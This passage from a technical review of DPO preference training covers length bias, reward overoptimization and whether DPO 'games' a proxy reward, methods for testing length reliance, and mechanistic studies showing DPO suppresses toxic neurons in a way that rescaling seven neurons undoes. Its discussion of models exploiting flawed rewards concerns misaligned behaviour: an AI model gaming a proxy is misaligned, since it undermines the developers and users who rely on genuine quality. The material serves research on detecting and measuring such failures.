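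With a separate reward model, a researcher can plot the proxy score and see where it diverges from the gold score. DPO has no comparable curve, because the average implicit reward over the trained model's own answers is, by definition, β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model. This average rises whenever the model moves further from the reference, whether or not its answers improve. This is one reason to agree with Rafailov and colleagues that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and similar methods, even though quality falls in a similar way to when a separate reward model is used.

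Their explanation for the fall is that the preference pairs leave most of the model's behavior undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, whether each has 50 percent or each has 0.5 percent and the unseen answer C has 99 percent. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so many models can reach the lowest loss, and some of them will put most of their probability on answers that nobody compared.

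Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to choose sequences of actions, using a single preference between two sequences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both of those sequences lost probability, and some sequences not seen in training gained a substantial share of it.

The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but it does not show that training finds them. In a language model, answers share weights, so what the network learns from the training pairs also changes the probability of answers outside them. A rough calculation shows how much a small reward for length can lengthen answers. Suppose the reference model's answers average 80 tokens and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which is roughly right for the dialogues that Park and colleagues used. Suppose also that DPO, with β = 0.1, adds an implicit reward of 0.0625 per 100 tokens. The trained model's probabilities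 are proportional to p_ref · exp(R/β), so the average length doubles to 160 tokens. At twice that reward, the average has no finite value.

The same length reward is hard to detect in the training pairs. The chosen answers in those dialogues were only about 4 tokens longer than the rejected ones, so it adds just 0.0025 to the average margin. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs here without a separate reward model.

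### Whether DPO games a proxy

People often say that a model trained with DPO "games" its reward. The argument for this starts with the labels, which record which answer won a comparison. Even the reward that best predicts these labels is therefore a proxy for quality, and it differs from quality wherever annotators, judges or the choice of generators favored something else.

The DPO loss falls when the model uses any feature that predicts the preference labels, so the implicit reward will often include some reward for length, for the reasons given in the previous section.

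Finally, the trained model's answers leave the range of the training data. Park and colleagues found this for length, and the link between length and quality is least reliable outside that range. Together, these premises imply that training raises a flawed measure where it no longer tracks quality. Wang and colleagues count this as reward hacking and list DPO with reinforcement learning among the methods that apply "strong search pressure" to a proxy.

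A critic could argue that overlong answers after DPO are an extrapolation error, like extending a regression line past the last data point, rather than exploitation of a reward. Exploiting a reward usually involves a feedback loop. In reinforcement learning, a model may happen to write a 600-token answer, get a high score for it, and become more likely to write another. Ordinary DPO has no such loop because it is offline, meaning that it never scores an answer the model has just written.

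The critic is right that offline DPO doesn't search for weaknesses in a scorer, as "gaming" suggests. But this doesn't show that DPO is safe from the errors such a search would find. By the formula in the first section, fitting the implicit reward also determines the model's probabilities. If the fitted reward is too high for long answers, the model becomes more likely to write them, even if no one ever scores one.

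*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It proves that any model PPO finds by exploiting a learned reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. But some models that minimize the DPO loss favor unseen answers without maximizing PPO's objective.

Barla and colleagues argue that DPO and the older pipeline share a weakness because both treat an estimated reward as if it were exact. Both favor an answer with a slightly higher estimated reward than another, even if that estimate is much less certain. Barla and colleagues instead train several models on separate parts of the data and give an answer high probability only if all the models do. This beat DPO in their tests, but it probably helps more with noise than with length bias. If the chosen answers are longer in every part of the data, all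 the models will learn to prefer length, and there will be no disagreement to penalize.

Comparing offline methods with online ones, which train on the model's own new answers, also suggests that the feedback loop is not the whole problem. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that quality rose and then fell as divergence increased for both kinds of method on four datasets. The online methods reached higher peak quality and generally did better at the same divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline methods do worse because their penalty on drift applies only to the answers in the dataset, not to what the model now writes. If so, scoring the model's new answers with an imperfect reward does less damage than leaving them out of training.

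The part of the Goodhart argument that holds up concerns where reward errors matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, distinguishes how well a reward fits the preference data from how reliable it is on the answers that optimization will favor. A reward can fit the data well and still be unreliable on those answers, whether it is implicit in the model or separate. Saying that a model "games" its reward is misleading for a single offline run. The word fits better when developers run DPO in rounds and a judge compares the model's latest answers, because this creates a feedback loop.

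### A frozen scorer and a refitted one

An experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* shows what happens when a proxy stays fixed while the model changes. It used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to train a model to imitate 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adult and child users. For each audience, a small classifier learned to tell these demonstrations from the trained model's answers using eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, several measures of topic, and length. The more an answer resembled a demonstration, the higher its reward.

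The model was Qwen2.5 3B after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. With the classifier frozen, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the model's answers above real demonstrations about 92 percent of the time. When the classifier was repeatedly refitted to the model's recent answers, length stayed near 648 tokens and the classifier could barely distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations.

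The classifier's weights show why longer answers scored higher. Ignoring interactions with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the classifier's odds that it is a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. Longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations when the classifier was first trained, but not at three times the usual length.

The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 79.0 percent before any reinforcement learning.

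| Features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Freezing the classifier seriously reduced quality only when length was one of the features, so the extra length probably caused most of the loss. A judge that favors length can't explain this result, since the model with the longest answers did worst.

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score will be higher by b · d · log k, assuming the constants stay the same. The benefit comes entirely from the part of the curve that they attribute mainly to extremal failure, and regressional error remains.

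A DPO dataset is also fixed, but it is only loosely analogous to the frozen classifier. In the same study, DPO with the demonstrations as chosen answers and the model's earlier answers as rejected ones reached 82.0 percent after fine-tuning, so fixed pairs need not lead to a collapse. Generating new pairs would not necessarily have the same effect as refitting the classifier. Refitting could lower the reward for length because the demonstrations served as a standard, and the model's answers had become longer than them. A judge that prefers the longer of two new answers has no such standard, which may be why answers can keep growing when developers run DPO in rounds.

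### What a hump can reveal

A hump shows that the model's measured quality fell while it kept changing in ways that lowered the training loss or increased its divergence, but it doesn't show which feature the model followed. Rafailov and colleagues still found a hump, possibly a worse one, after adding Park and colleagues' length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Length was therefore not the only cause on those summaries, although on dialogues the penalty had let a run keep improving after plain DPO's early peak.

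"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" measures how much of the variance in implicit reward length explains on the models' own answers. Length explained more in the smaller models, which fits the idea that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. It also explained more in runs that stayed close to the reference model than in those that moved far from it. If length were the main reason answer quality declines far from the reference model, one might expect the opposite. This evidence isn't decisive, because length can explain a smaller share of the variance even if its effect stays the same, when other changes in the model's probabilities grow.

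Other causes could produce the same curve. The model might follow a different shortcut, such as adding headings, memorize noise in the labels, or move probability to unseen text of poor quality. Gao and colleagues also warn against using divergence, the horizontal axis, to compare how much different methods have optimized, because they found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning reach the same gain at very different divergences.

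The usual training statistics don't show where win rate peaks. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between win rate and either reward accuracy or training loss, except that larger models did better on both counts with IPO. Barla and colleagues advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

The absence of a hump doesn't rule out a length shortcut either. Regressional error can leave quality flat or rising slowly while length grows, and a judge biased toward long answers can hide a decline. Stopping at the peak also doesn't remove a length preference, since in the simplified model of the previous section, stopping early left weight on length that further training would have removed.

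## Tests on outputs that separate length from quality

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and the better answer is longer in 700 of them. A model that always prefers the longer answer gets 70 percent of the pairs right, and so does a model that ignores length and recognizes the better answer 70 percent of the time in every kind of pair. Their results differ when the 300 conflict pairs, in which the better answer is shorter, are scored separately. The first model gets none of those right, and the second still gets 70 percent.

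| Model | Better answer longer (700 pairs) | Better answer shorter (300 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Relies partly on length | 85% | 35% | 70% |
| Ignores length | 70% | 70% | 70% |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images, uses this split to define length bias as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. The three models in the table have length biases of 100, 50 and 0 points. A negative value would mean a preference for short answers. With 300 conflict pairs, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points.

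The split needs no new data, but the two groups of pairs may differ in more than length. A longer answer often wins because the shorter one has an obvious omission. When the shorter answer wins, the longer one may contain a subtle mistake. A model with no length bias could then do worse on the conflict pairs because they are harder, so better tests have to control length directly.

### Win rates at equal length

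Most developers test a DPO model by having a judge compare its answers with those of a baseline, and longer answers tend to win. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on AlpacaEval, the benchmark used in the comparison of DPO variants above. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3 percent when it was told to be as detailed as possible.

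To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices for each model:

log-odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γ(x)

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. The standard deviation of those length differences is s, and φ measures how strongly they affect the judge's choice. Because tanh levels off, a very large length difference counts only slightly more than a large one. The last term describes the difficulty of the prompt x. Dubois and colleagues then set Δ to zero for every prompt, keep the other terms, and average the predicted chances of winning.

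For example, suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21, and the model wins 55 percent of the time. At equal length it would win 40 percent of the time.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9 percent for concise answers to 51.6 percent for detailed ones. The correction also reversed the order of a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, and Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388. The DPO model's win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent, while Claude 3 Opus's rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than the voters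 did, though the improvement is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effects of anything correlated with it. If a model writes longer answers to the prompts it handles best, φ absorbs some of the quality of those answers, and setting Δ to zero removes it. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones already about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. A mild penalty on φ reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2 percent.

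*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises another problem, which is especially relevant to DPO. The regression learns the effect of length from answers that are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If every answer is longer, the estimate of the model's performance at equal length is an extrapolation. One model in that paper wrote 1,883 characters more on average than the model it came from. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers to get data at comparable lengths.

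### References of matching length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* introduces AdapAlpaca, which avoids the extrapolation by changing the baseline. GPT-4 writes reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each test answer with a reference from the same range. The paper applies this method to TÜLU 2, a family of open models from 2023, before and after DPO.

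| Size | Mean length before and after DPO | Gain in win rate, AlpacaEval | Gain in win rate, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.73 (3.60 → 8.33) | 3.20 (5.84 → 9.04) |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.47 (4.35 → 10.82) | 5.10 (8.07 → 13.17) |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.33 (7.34 → 15.67) | 6.96 (10.94 → 17.90) |

DPO still helps at matched length, but the gain is about 1.5 points smaller than on AlpacaEval at each model size. That is a third of the AlpacaEval gain for the 7B model and a sixth for the 70B model. The win rates start from different levels, so points may understate the change. DPO multiplied the 7B model's odds of winning by 2.4 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 on AdapAlpaca, where lengths are matched. With 805 prompts, a 1.5-point difference in one model could be chance, so the agreement across three sizes is better evidence that the gain shrinks.

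Matching length can also hide real improvement. Suppose DPO taught a model to include a safety warning that it used to omit. Its answers would now be longer, so they would be compared with longer references that probably contain the warning too, and some of the improvement would not show up in the score. The AlpacaEval gain includes the effect of everything that came with the extra words, while the AdapAlpaca gain includes little of it, so the true improvement probably lies between them.

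The matching is also loose, since a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word reference. The paper acknowledges that forcing a reference to a given length may change its quality.

It also compares both methods with human ratings, using GPT-4 answers to prompts that asked for different styles. All figures below are win rates against ordinary GPT-4 answers or length-matched references.

| Style of answer | People, unequal lengths | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched lengths | GPT-4 judge, matched lengths |
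|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled regression estimates what people would choose if the answers were equally long, so it should be compared with human ratings at matched length. Its estimates differ from those ratings by 6, 2 and 10 points. The paper concludes that the method is unreliable because its estimates are up to 24 points away from what people chose, but those people were comparing answers of unequal length. The judge using matched references is still more accurate, with an error of about one point.

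### Judges that prefer long answers

Both methods use a model as the judge, and its bias can distort the result wherever answer lengths still differ. Ferrara and colleagues had this problem with their eight-billion-parameter models. The judge's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO, which wrote the longest answers. Plain DPO scored 6.5 and their own method 6.1, and they say they can't separate this difference from the effect of the tokens their method removed.

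Newer judges may be less biased toward longer answers, but recent results conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in each, about a tenth of the length and style effects in studies from 2023. It warns against generalizing because it used a single rubric and one fixed way of varying length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, although their position bias had almost disappeared.

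In medical evaluations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and up to 3 places better on longer conversations. These figures compare answers that the same judge ranked for the same question, adjusting for which model wrote them. They don't show how much of the advantage was bias, since a longer medical answer may cover more of what a patient needs.

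*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length bias from a reasonable preference for complete answers by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. A good judge should not prefer an answer because of added filler, but should prefer a complete answer to a truncated one. All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalized filler, while the other three tended to favor it. A developer can run the same check on a judge before using it to compare a DPO model with its predecessor.

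Tasks with known answers avoid the problem because they need no judge to decide which solution is right. Fein and colleagues used a grade-school math test, which covers only a narrow part of what people ask chatbots.

### Rewriting an answer to change its length

A length preference is only one of the things that affect a model's win rate. The counterfactual test described earlier measures this preference more directly by changing only an answer's length and recording how the implicit reward changes.

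Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to do this with imperfect rewrites. They studied separate reward models, but the procedure needs only a number for each answer, so it would also work with the implicit reward. They estimate the average change in reward over many such edits. For length:

effect = average of [ R(x, long version) − R(x, short version) ]

Long and short answers in a dataset differ in more than length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. Asking a language model to change only the length of an answer is better, but models also tidy up whatever they rewrite.

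Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a property that shouldn't matter, whether a movie review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

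To correct for this, they rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review so that it began with a vowel again, and the reward was again −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference in reward is zero, as it should be. Across the dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the other estimates moved further from zero.

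To measure the effect of length, an evaluator would shorten a long answer, lengthen the result, and compare the two rewrites. For a short answer, the evaluator would lengthen first and then shorten. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60 in 2024.

The correction works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the property under study. Typo correction meets the first condition because GPT-4o fixes typos either way. Changes in length probably don't meet it, because shortening an answer tends to remove facts and lengthening it tends to add or invent them, so the two versions will differ in content as well as length. The instruction to the rewriter matters for the same reason. "Repeat yourself" comes close to changing length alone, but "add detail" also changes the content.

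*DynaCF* limits the damage from editing by removing filler with fixed rules instead of letting a model rewrite freely, though its edits can still remove useful content. It measures the change in the reward margin and counts preference flips, cases where the edited answer drops below the rejected one in reward. A flip shows that surface features had decided that pair's outcome.

Reber and colleagues applied their method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons had suggested. They conclude that length bias in reward models "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. This seriously challenges some of the evidence on DPO. Park and colleagues' finding that length explained much of the variance in implicit reward is a naive correlation of this kind, because the longer answers could also have been better or worse in other ways.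 But the result doesn't explain away the doubling of answer length after DPO, which is measured directly from the outputs.

A small effect in a rewrite test may still matter. By the calculation in the section on Goodhart's law, an implicit reward of 0.0625 per 100 tokens could double the length of a model's answers. If the difference in reward between two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 1, detecting that effect reliably takes about 2,000 pairs of rewrites. The test should also use answers written by the DPO model, because Park and colleagues found almost no link between length and reward on the training data.

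### Test sets that break the correlation

A model that gives length some weight may still choose well when length usually predicts which answer is better. Researchers therefore build test sets in which the training data's correlation between length and quality is absent or reversed.

In the opening example, if the better answer were longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the length rule would score 50 percent, the model that partly relies on length 60 percent and the model that ignores length 70 percent. If the better answer were shorter in 700 of the 1,000 pairs, the scores would be 30, 50 and 70 percent. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports a similar drop for a related bias toward informative answers. Judges scored above 65 percent when informativeness was misleading in 32 percent of pairs, but barely beat guessing when it was misleading in half.

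*RM-Bench* (2024) is a public test set for reward models that includes pairs in which the better answer is concise and the worse one is verbose. In *DynaCF*, an ordinary four-billion-parameter reward model got 91.3 percent of RM-Bench's easy pairs right and 41.3 percent of its hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. The overall score of 69.0 percent does not show that the model did worse than chance on the hard pairs.

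*RM-Bench* reports that reward models with higher accuracy on the pairs of concise and verbose answers produced language models whose win rates held up better under length control. This is a correlation across reward models, and the more accurate ones may simply have been better overall. The same test can be run on a DPO model by using its implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

Researchers can control the correlation between a feature and answer quality exactly by inserting the feature themselves. In their work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues took pairs from a safety dataset in which the safe answer is always the better one and added different numbers of the same emoji to the two answers. The safe answer usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Even with 500 ties added to the training data to discourage the shortcut, Llama 3.2 1B models chose the safe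 answer in only 59 to 68 percent of the reversed pairs, depending on how the team picked the ties.

Emojis are easier to control than length, because deleting them leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A reversed test for length needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and someone has to write or find them. Selecting such pairs from an existing dataset takes less work than writing them, but they may be unusually hard.

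Accuracy on reversed pairs also doesn't detect moderate reliance on length. Hypothetical model A from earlier, which gave length only a small weight, would get every pair right unless the wrong answer was more than 900 tokens longer. Its correct choices would not reveal its preference for length, which could still make its own answers longer.

### The reward margin on ties

A tie is a pair of answers of equal quality that differ in a shortcut feature, so a model that has learned only the intended preference should give both answers the same implicit reward. Any margin between them must come from the shortcut. Moya and colleagues therefore measure shortcut reliance by the mean squared margin on a set of ties kept out of training:

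reliance = average of (margin on tie)²

They call this quantity counterfactual energy. In the simplified model of weighted features, two tied answers have the same intended features, so the intended part of the margin is zero.

The order of the two answers in a tie is arbitrary, so the sign of the margin is too. Squaring the margin removes the sign and keeps opposite preferences from canceling. Suppose a model favors the longer answer by 0.5 on half the ties and the shorter answer by 0.5 on the other half. The average effect of length is zero, so a rewrite test that reported only this average would detect no effect, but the mean squared margin is 0.25.

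On a tie made by adding 100 tokens of padding to one answer, hypothetical models A and B have squared margins of 0.01 and 0.81, so the measure separates them where the training pairs could not. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to fixed answers. Researchers can also measure reliance on length by changing a model's activations, as a later section describes.

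Squaring also discards the direction of the preference. On held-out pairs, Ferrara and colleagues found that Park and colleagues' length penalty removed 77 to 89 percent of the extra tokens that DPO added but left the model with a slight preference for the shorter answer. From the mean squared margin alone, a reader would conclude that the model relied on length but could not tell that the correction had gone too far. Also reporting the average margin of the longer answer over the shorter one would show this.

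The measure also depends on scale. Doubling a model's log-ratios quadruples the mean squared margin, although the share of the reward that comes from length stays the same. A model that has barely moved from the reference will have a value near zero even if length is all it has learned, so it is safer to compare the figure with the mean squared margin on ordinary pairs from the same model.

Answers in real ties are also not exactly equal in quality. If one is slightly clearer, a good model will give it a higher reward, and the measure will count that as shortcut reliance. A set of equally good answers of the same length could serve as a baseline for this error.

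Moya and colleagues support the measure with a mathematical argument and some indirect evidence. In their simplified model, lowering the measure also lowers the true reliance on shortcut features if the ties vary in the same way as those features do in the training data. In simulations where they could compute the true reliance, it fell as accuracy on reversed pairs rose. For language models they reported only accuracy, and they used the measure as one way to choose ties for training (see the section on training data). They leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural text, which is the main obstacle to using the measure for length.

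### Changes that an average margin hides

Even with good test pairs, a model's average margin can rise while the model gets worse on many of them. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one objective and then on another, measuring every margin against the original model. In one run, the objectives were helpfulness and then harmlessness. After the second stage, the average margin on the helpfulness pairs had risen from 0.622 to 1.230, but reward accuracy on them had fallen from 67.3 to 57.4 percent.

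The average margin can rise while more margins fall below zero because margins have no upper limit. In a set of 100 pairs, ten margins that each rise by 10 add 1 to the average, even if another 20 fall from just above zero to just below it. A developer who watched only the average margin would have thought the model had improved at recognizing helpful answers.

Bhandari and colleagues sorted pairs into four equal groups by their margin after the first stage. They computed the margin from average log-probability per token, which removes some of the effect of length. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on the dialogues from the original DPO experiments, the helpfulness margin improved for only 39.3 percent of pairs, and the pairs with the largest margins lost the most. Some of that loss may be regression to the mean, since pairs chosen for unusually large margins will tend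 to have smaller ones later. Regression to the mean can't explain the results on UltraFeedback, where the pairs with the largest margins gained the most.

In the same study, Bhandari and colleagues trained the model separately on pairs labeled for verbosity and on pairs labeled for coherence, using β = 0.3 and a single pass over the data. The verbosity run took about 69 training steps and the coherence run about 58.

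| Training objective | Average margin on that objective | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 4.048 | 86.1% |
| Coherence | 0.925 | 66.0% |

Verbosity was much easier to learn than coherence. The margins exaggerate the difference because the implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens, and answers that differ in verbosity usually differ in length. The accuracy gap doesn't have this problem. After the model learned coherence, its accuracy on the verbosity pairs fell to 45.3 percent, slightly below chance, so learning coherence didn't make it favor verbosity.

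Sorting pairs by length difference instead of by margin would adapt the method to test for a length shortcut. As the correct answer went from longer than the wrong one to shorter, model A's margins would fall only slightly, while model B's would turn negative. Plotting margin against length difference would show how strong the preference is and where length starts to outweigh correctness.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

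These tests can only detect shortcuts that someone already suspects, and no list of possible shortcuts is complete. A model could pass every length test and still favor answers with confident openings or tidy headings.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases in language models that act as judges. A larger model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias, such as extra length, while trying to keep its content the same. When the judge picks the rewritten answer, the system prompts it to explain its choice, then to expand on that explanation. The larger model reads these explanations and proposes new biases. The system tests each proposed bias on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, and keeps it for the next round if adding it raises the judge's error rate.

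The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, including a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Rewriting answers to trigger these biases raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 41.7 to 52.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Lai and colleagues checked that the effect didn't come from the rewritten answers being longer. But the system accepts any bias that raises the error rate, however slightly, so some may be noise.

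The method would need changes to work on a DPO model's implicit reward, because that reward comes with no explanations to read. A developer could collect pairs of answers that people rate as equally good, compute the reward margin for each pair, and read the pairs with the largest margins. If the higher-reward answers share a feature other than length, that feature would be a candidate for the next round of rewrites.

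## What DPO changes inside a model

The tests so far use only a model's answers and the probabilities it gives them. They can show that a model prefers longer answers, but not which internal computations DPO changed to produce that preference. Researchers have studied DPO's internal changes most closely for toxicity, where the intended feature is easy to define because the chosen answer in each pair is harmless and the rejected one is abusive.

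### Toxic neurons that DPO leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, to tell toxic internet comments from harmless ones. It correctly classified 94 percent of comments held out of training. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream.

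Lee and colleagues then looked for neurons whose output vectors (the vectors they add to the stream) lay close to the probe's direction. These neurons raised the probability of swear words and insults.

They made 24,576 preference pairs for DPO, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen answer was the model's ordinary continuation. For the rejected answer, they used the probe to push the model toward toxic text as it wrote. They tested the trained model on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text.

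| Model | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 |
| After subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer | 0.245 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with the input weights of seven toxic neurons multiplied by 10 | 0.458 |

DPO more than halved the toxicity score but barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after training and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the network (1 means that two vectors point the same way). The toxic neurons kept the same output vectors but activated less.

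A neuron responds when the residual stream lies far enough along its input weights. After DPO, the stream reached the toxic neurons with a nearly constant shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. This moved it out of the region where those neurons respond. The offset came from tiny changes to the output vectors of many earlier neurons. Most of those vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but most GPT-2 neurons are inactive at any moment, and inactive neurons give a small negative response. Multiplying the changes by this negative response reversed their sign, so they added to the offset.

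The last row of the table shows that this change is easy to undo. Larger input weights widen the region in which a neuron responds, so the shifted residual stream activates the toxic neurons again. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

### A shift spread over half the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether quieting the toxic neurons alone has an effect similar to DPO's. They used GPT-2 medium and three newer models, with the same kind of probe and the same DPO pairs. In each model, they picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. They then ran the original model with these neurons' activations fixed at their average values in the DPO model, a technique known as activation patching. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of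 DPO's reduction in toxicity.

To find the rest, they calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the toxic direction changed:

change = (response before × output vector before − response after × output vector after) · w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If a neuron's output vector has a component of 0.5 along w and its response falls from 0.20 to 0.18, its toxic contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.09. Another neuron's output vector points away from toxicity, with a component of −0.5 along w. If its response rises from −0.10 to −0.08, its toxic contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the same reduction.

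Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons reduced their toxic contribution after DPO, and the others increased it. The DPO model's lower toxicity is the net result. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced their contribution into four groups, according to whether the neuron's output vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its response was positive or negative before DPO. They then patched the groups into the original model.

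In the table, the percentages in brackets give each intervention's reduction as a share of DPO's.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Probe's direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (24%) | 0.139 (121%) | 0.310 (70%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.335 (63%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.260 (94%) |
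| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16%) | 0.138 (117%) | 0.350 (50%) |

Finding four groups is not much of a discovery, because sorting any set of neurons by two signs gives four groups. Yang and colleagues also chose these neurons knowing what DPO had done, and the groups together contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity, which is more than half the neurons in the network. Patching can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved the other way. The effects of patching don't simply add up, so the percentages are only rough estimates of each group's share. In Mistral 7B, patching the 256 toxic neurons lowered the score to 0.455, while patching one of the four groups, with about 71,000 neurons, lowered it only to 0.502.

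Another of their experiments is more convincing because it uses nothing from the DPO model. They changed the response of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent, each in the direction that would reduce its toxic contribution. The toxicity scores were 0.203, 0.241, 0.216 and 0.125 for the four models in the order of the table, matching or beating DPO each time. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the change lowered a measure of how well the model continues Wikipedia sentences from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

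In both studies, DPO makes small changes throughout the network that add up to a shift in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues think this shift reduces toxic text by keeping the toxic neurons less active, while Yang and colleagues find that most of the reduction comes from many small contributions by other neurons. The experiment that undid DPO doesn't settle which explanation is right, because making seven toxic neurons far more responsive could bring back toxic text even if DPO had reduced it by some other route.

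### DPO as a steering vector

Changes spread over many neurons can still add up to a single direction, because all the neurons write to the same residual stream. In the table above, subtracting the probe's direction achieved between half and nearly all of DPO's reduction. Adding or subtracting a fixed vector like this is called steering.

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) claims that DPO mainly shifts a model's activations along one vector shared across prompts. According to a third-party summary of the paper, the shifts on different prompts have cosine similarities above 0.9. Subtracting the shared vector returns the model to its original toxicity, and adding more of it improves alignment scores up to a point. The paper's subtitle summarizes its view that preference-trained models "Learn to Behave, not to Believe".

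The argument starts from the last step of a language model's computation, which *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out. The model gives each token a score by multiplying the final activations h by a vector e that belongs to that token. The log-probability of a token is its score minus a constant shared by all tokens, and the constant cancels when one compares two tokens:

log p(A) − log p(B) = h · (e_A − e_B)

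The most efficient way to raise the probability of A relative to B is therefore to change h along e_A − e_B, whatever the prompt. If the rejected tokens in a dataset are mostly swear words and the chosen ones mostly aren't, the changes from different pairs will point in similar directions and add up to something like a steering vector.

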